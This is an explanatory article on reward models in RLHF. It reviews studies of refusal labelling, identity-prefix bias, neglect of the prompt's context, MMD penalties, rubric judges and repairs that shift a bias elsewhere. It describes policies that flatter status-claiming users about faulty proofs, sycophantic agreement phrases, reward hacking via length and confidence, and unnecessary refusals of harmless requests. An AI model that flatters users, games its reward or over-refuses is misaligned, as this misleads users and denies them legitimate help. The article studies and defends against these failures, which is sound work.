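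With separate labels, a developer can penalise harmful responses everywhere and refusals only when the request is harmless:

| Request | Response | Harmful response? | Refusal? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | No | Yes | None |
| Harmful | Refusal, followed by instructions | Yes | Yes | For harm |
| Harmless | Refusal | No | Yes | For refusing |
| Harmless | Helpful answer | No | No | None |

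A response-only score cannot distinguish a justified refusal from an unnecessary one with the same wording. The request's label distinguishes them, but adding it to the reward as a bonus or penalty would achieve nothing, because it would be a prompt offset, the same for every response to a prompt. The label is useful only for deciding whether a refusal counts against the response, a context interaction that the task calls for.

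Separate labels also record both parts of a mixed answer. The main refusal label in *Which Words a Model Fears* covers any response in which the assistant says it can't or won't do what the user asked, even if it then provides the requested content. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* gives each answer only one label, and usable harmful help outweighs any refusal. An answer that refuses and then gives usable harmful instructions therefore counts as a refusal in the first study and as compliance in the second.

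A judge can also read other responses. The refusal judge in *Which Words a Model Fears* reads all ten responses to a prompt in one call, which the paper warns can correlate the labelling errors within that prompt. In training, such a judge could also let one response change the scores of the others. Their average, which serves as the leave-one-out baseline, would then depend on that response and could bias the update.

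### Irrelevant text that changes the ranking

In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of short statements of identity on reward models that read two candidate responses together and choose between them. They placed a sentence such as "I am a woman." before a response and left the rest unchanged.

In one test, both candidates were the same response with different prefixes, so an unbiased model should choose each half the time. In another, the researchers added prefixes to a better and a worse response and measured how often the model still chose the better one. These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, trained on answers to legal questions from Reddit, with upvotes as the measure of quality:

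| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Same response, "I am a woman." against no prefix | Chosen 98.8% of the time |
| Same response, "I am a woman." against "I am a man." | Chosen 90.5% of the time |
| Better against worse response, no prefixes | 79.1% correct |
| "I am a woman." on the better response only | 88.0% correct |
| "I am a woman." on the worse response only | 61.1% correct |

A tiny but consistent bonus could produce the 98.8%, so that figure is weak evidence of how large the effect is. The drop in accuracy is better evidence, because it means the prefix often outweighed the difference in quality between two answers. On human resources questions, accuracy fell to 47% when the better answer began with "I am a man." and the worse one with "I am a woman."

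The training data seem to be the main source of the bias. Before training, the preferred prefix varied between language models. After training on Reddit answers, all the models scored "I am a woman." above both "I am a man." and no prefix. Models trained on HH-RLHF, whose responses are machine-written, scored responses with no gender prefix highest.

The prefix was part of the response, so a policy could learn to write it, and no per-prompt baseline would remove the bonus. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the same sentence in a user's message would change which response scores best. The swap test by Demir and colleagues changed only the prompt and did find such an interaction, though a much smaller one.

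Kumar and colleagues reduced the bias by adding copies of each training pair with random prefixes and the original label. Accuracy then depended much less on the prefixes and fell little on ordinary pairs. Training on prefixes about race also helped with prefixes about gender, though less than training on gender prefixes. The method assumes that the prefix never changes which answer is better, but it would for some medical questions.

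*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses a related technique, training the reward model on pairs of responses that differ only in irrelevant ways and are labelled as ties. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) instead builds fairness constraints into the reward model's training.

### Relevant text that leaves the ranking unchanged

*The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced Contrast Instructions, an early test of the opposite failure. The test pairs similar instructions that need different responses, such as questions about the primary colours in subtractive and additive colour models. Reward models with 7 billion parameters chose the right response to an instruction 53.6% of the time and the right instruction for a given response 49.4% of the time, both close to chance. The human baseline was 82.8% and 81.7%,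 but it came from three of the paper's authors judging 100 examples.

The 49.4% is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from comparing scores for one response under two instructions. The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't set a common zero point for scores across prompts, so a reward model could rank the responses to every prompt perfectly and still fail this test. The 53.6% doesn't have this problem, because both responses are scored under the same instruction.

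*Lost in the Context* (Dou, Chen et al., 2025) tested an 8-billion-parameter reward model on HH-RLHF conversations, deleting more and more of the context from the beginning. With the full context, the model agreed with the human preference 72.0% of the time. Deleting half the context lowered this to 71.9%, deleting 90% to 68.5%, and deleting 97% to 61.8%.

The deletions spared the newest text, so this result may not mean that the model ignores most of what it reads. The researchers found that the information needed to judge a response tends to be near the end of the context, so a careful human judge might also have lost little accuracy. They also edited some contexts so that a good response no longer fitted, and its score stayed high. But the zero point of the scores can shift between contexts, so a high score under the edited context doesn't show that the response would beat a more suitable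 one there.

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, avoided this problem by measuring the gap between two responses' scores. They took pairs of responses from two datasets, replaced the prompts with random others, and scored the pairs with a public 8-billion-parameter reward model. The gaps stayed centred on their original values. Some of this is reasonable, since a clear response is better than a garbled one under almost any prompt. But if the gap is just as large when neither response is relevant to the prompt, the prompt can't be contributing much to it.

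### Training the reward model to use the prompt

Mao and colleagues split each reward into a prompt-free part, which depends only on the response, and a prompt-related part, which depends on both. Write Δr(x) for the gap between two responses under prompt x. The prompt-free gap d is the number that solves

E[σ(Δr(x) − d)] = ½

where the average is over prompts that could have led to these two responses. A simple search finds d without another reward model, but someone has to estimate how likely each prompt is to produce both responses.

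With two equally likely prompts, the prompt-free gap d is the midpoint of the two prompts' gaps. The gap is 1.5 for the faulty proof and 1.2 for the corrected one, so d is 1.35 and the prompt-related part is only +0.15 or −0.15. The reward model scores criticism higher by a similar amount whether or not the proof has a fault. A better reward model might have gaps of +1.5 and −1.5, which would make d zero.

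In training, the method postpones pairs whose preferred response already has a large prompt-free advantage, because the reward model can rank them correctly without the prompt. With an 8-billion-parameter model, this raised average accuracy on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, from 72% to 82%. The gain isn't direct evidence that the model uses the prompt more.

In a second experiment, the researchers added training examples that asked for the longest or shortest possible response, and reversed the original preference to match. This lowered the RewardBench average of an ordinary 1-billion-parameter reward model from 52.0 to 46.4, but with the new method the average was 51.6. The method kept the average higher largely by giving priority to the original examples, so the reward model may not have learned to follow requests about length.

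A reward model's prompt-free preference can be right while its prompt-related preference is wrong. For the faulty proof, the gap is 0.5 with the professor's title and 1.5 without it. The prompt-free gap of 1.0 correctly favours pointing out the mistake, and the prompt-related part is the error. The decomposition can therefore help with a reward model that neglects the prompt, but it could make a model more sensitive to a user's status.

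Dou and colleagues train the reward model's attention, the internal weights that determine how much each token contributes to the result. A language model marks the relevant parts of the context, and the training loss encourages the reward model to attend to them evenly. Average accuracy on four other test sets rose from 58.8% to 60.7%. On summarisation, policies trained with the new reward model won 62% of comparisons against policies trained with a standard one and lost 29%. One would expect summarisation to benefit most, because nobody can judge a summary without the original text.

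### Penalising dependence on a feature

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, penalise a reward model if its scores depend on a feature that should not matter. They sort the training examples into bins by that feature and minimise

L_BT + λ · Σ MMD(p_m, p_m′)

L_BT is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, p_m is the distribution of scores in bin m, and the sum covers all pairs of bins. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart two distributions are. A second version of the penalty compares chosen responses only with chosen ones and rejected responses only with rejected ones.

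Equal score distributions don't guarantee equal treatment. Suppose that pointing out the mistake scores 2 and praise scores 0.5 for an ordinary user, and that these scores are swapped for a professor. Each bin then contains one score of 2 and one of 0.5, so the basic penalty is zero even though the ranking has reversed. The second version penalises this reversal if the labels favour pointing out the mistake for both users. If labellers preferred praise when the user was a professor, that penalty would be zero too. The paper acknowledges that matching distributions is necessary but not sufficient for a reward model to ignore a feature.

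In the sycophancy experiment, the researchers added "Yes, you are right." to the start of the chosen response in 80% of the training pairs, and to the rejected response in the rest. They then trained policies on the resulting reward models and measured the share of test prompts on which all 50 sampled responses agreed in this way. It was 92.7% with the ordinary reward model, 62.6% with the basic penalty and 19.8% with the second version. In every prompt the user's suggested answer was correct, so agreeing was truthful. The experiment shows that the penalty can suppress a phrase that labellers happened to reward, but it gives no direct evidence about agreement with false claims.

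The penalty also reduced the average effect of gender, race and age on yes-or-no decisions, from 0.121 to 0.058 with the basic version and 0.084 with the second. Its effect on accuracy depended on the task and the version. On film reviews that mentioned a particular topic, such as the music, policies trained with the ordinary reward model classified the sentiment correctly 72–76% of the time. The basic version raised this to 86–89%, but the second lowered it to 56–61%. On restaurant reviews, both versions raised accuracy to at least 97%.

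### Rubrics tied to the facts in a prompt

A rubric can state what a good response to a particular prompt must contain, but the judge still has to check for it. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes a patient who asks how often to have checkups after a heart procedure and whether this varies by region. The rubric requires the response to ask where the patient lives. The response only mentioned that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge gave it credit anyway.

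To see how common this is, the researchers took 1,000 responses that had earned credit and deleted the content that the rubric required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When only generic statements were deleted, the judges kept 93.1% and 95.0% of the credit, respectively. The judges therefore responded to the missing content, but still gave credit far too often.

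*MetaRubric* pairs each training prompt with a copy in which one relevant fact has changed, such as the patient's age. Each prompt has its own rubric, with labels that record which requirements stay the same and which change. The judge gives each requirement three scores, and only the lowest counts:

credit = min(satisfaction, coverage, support)

Coverage measures whether the required content is present, satisfaction measures whether that content meets the requirement, and support measures whether the response and the permitted evidence back it up. A response that states the wrong sample size covers the requirement but doesn't satisfy it.

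Compared with GRPO and a fixed rubric, the method raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, by 6.0, 6.8 and 20.4 percentage points for three small models. Its lead over the best alternative training algorithm was only 0.2 to 1.8 points, and each configuration was run once. Every version in the ablation study kept the paired prompts, so the experiments don't measure how much the pairs contributed.

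The changed detail in these pairs should alter the answer, whereas in Demir and colleagues' pairs it should not. A reward model needs both kinds of test, because one that ignored the prompt entirely would pass Demir and colleagues' test and fail this one.

### When a repair shifts the problem

A repaired reward model can push the policy towards a different fault. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO and subtracted a penalty for length from the reward. Responses became shorter, as intended, but other things changed too:

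| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Multiple-choice accuracy did not change, so a developer who checked only that score and the length would have thought the repair had worked. Without the penalty, confidence and factual accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty probably caused the changes in both. The researchers suggest that the penalty discourages hedging because hedging adds length, and that reward models favour confident answers.

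They also tested a published correction for length on five reward models. When all prompts were pooled, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But within single prompts, the four strongest models now favoured shorter responses, and for three of them this correlation was stronger than the one before the correction. Training with a per-prompt baseline uses only the differences within a prompt, so the pooled figure was misleading.

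Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set of responses can always distinguish a successful repair from one that shifts the problem, even if the test includes the true reward. The outcome also depends on which responses the policy tends to write, which a fixed set can't capture. Testing the policies trained before and after the repair can distinguish the two outcomes, but only for the faults the tests measure.

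Their experiment concerns length, a property of the response. Something similar may have happened with context when Demir and colleagues averaged rewards over two versions of a prompt. Their policy wrote fewer stereotypes but added paragraphs about the user's identity. Likewise, a reward model that has learned to ignore the word "professor" might still react to academic vocabulary.

### Five tests and what to do about the results

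The proof example can illustrate a sequence of tests. The last row assumes a KL penalty of β = 1 and a reference model that gives both responses equally often:

| Test | Result in the example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Share of reward variance between prompts | 74% | Subtract a per-prompt baseline, and avoid ranking responses across prompts |
| Same response under two prompts | The title adds 2.0 points on average | None, if training already subtracts the prompt's mean |
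| Same gap, after changing an irrelevant detail | The gap falls from 1.5 to 0.5 | Hide the detail, or train the reward model to ignore it |
| Same gap, after changing a relevant fact | The gap falls from 1.5 to 1.2 but should reverse | Train on pairs that the fact decides, or put the fact in the rubric |
| Behaviour of the trained policy | It praises the faulty proof 18% of the time, or 38% for a professor | Repair the reward model and test a newly trained policy |

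To measure the share of variance between prompts, a developer samples k responses to each of many prompts. The variance of the prompts' average scores is too high as an estimate, because averages of a few responses differ by chance. If s² is the average variance within a prompt, the corrected estimate is

between-prompt variance = variance of the averages − s²/k

With four responses per prompt and no offsets, the share would be 20% without the correction. The example needs no correction because the policy can write only those two responses.

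A large share is not a fault in itself, and a per-prompt baseline corrects for it. Where sampling a group takes too much compute, Wang, Shi and colleagues, in *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, train a second output of the reward model to predict each prompt's average score. They also show that large offsets can still matter, because a reward model may attach the bonus for a type of prompt to the format of its usual responses. Only a test on gaps can reveal such an error, as when their standard reward model ranked a technology article above an advertisement for a user who had asked for an advertising phrase.

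The prompt-swap test needs responses written under both versions of the prompt, since a reward model may favour a response under the prompt it was written for. The test on gaps then computes the context interaction for two of these responses. If the prompts differ only in an irrelevant detail, the interaction should be close to zero. If they differ in a relevant fact, it should have the right sign and, if the fact changes the answer, be large enough to change the ranking.

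A reward model that always picks the better response can still train a policy to treat users differently. In the example, the reward model prefers pointing out the mistake whether or not the user claims to be a professor, so its accuracy is 100%. Yet the policy praises the faulty proof about twice as often for users who claim to be professors. At the optimum, an interaction of size I changes the odds between the two responses by a factor of exp(I/β). For an interaction of 0.18, the average that Demir and colleagues' measurements imply for race, that factor is 1.2 with β = 1 and 6 with β = 0.1. Short training runs may stop well before the optimum, but the calculation shows why a small interaction can matter when the KL penalty is weak.

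Checking the policy doesn't require a full training run. Lamparth and colleagues recommend choosing the best of several sampled responses or running reinforcement learning briefly, with at least two starting policies. They advise measuring length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. To test the effect of context, the developer should also give the policy both versions of each prompt and compare its responses. The developer must make the same comparison on the starting policy, because a difference that existed before training is not evidence against the reward model.
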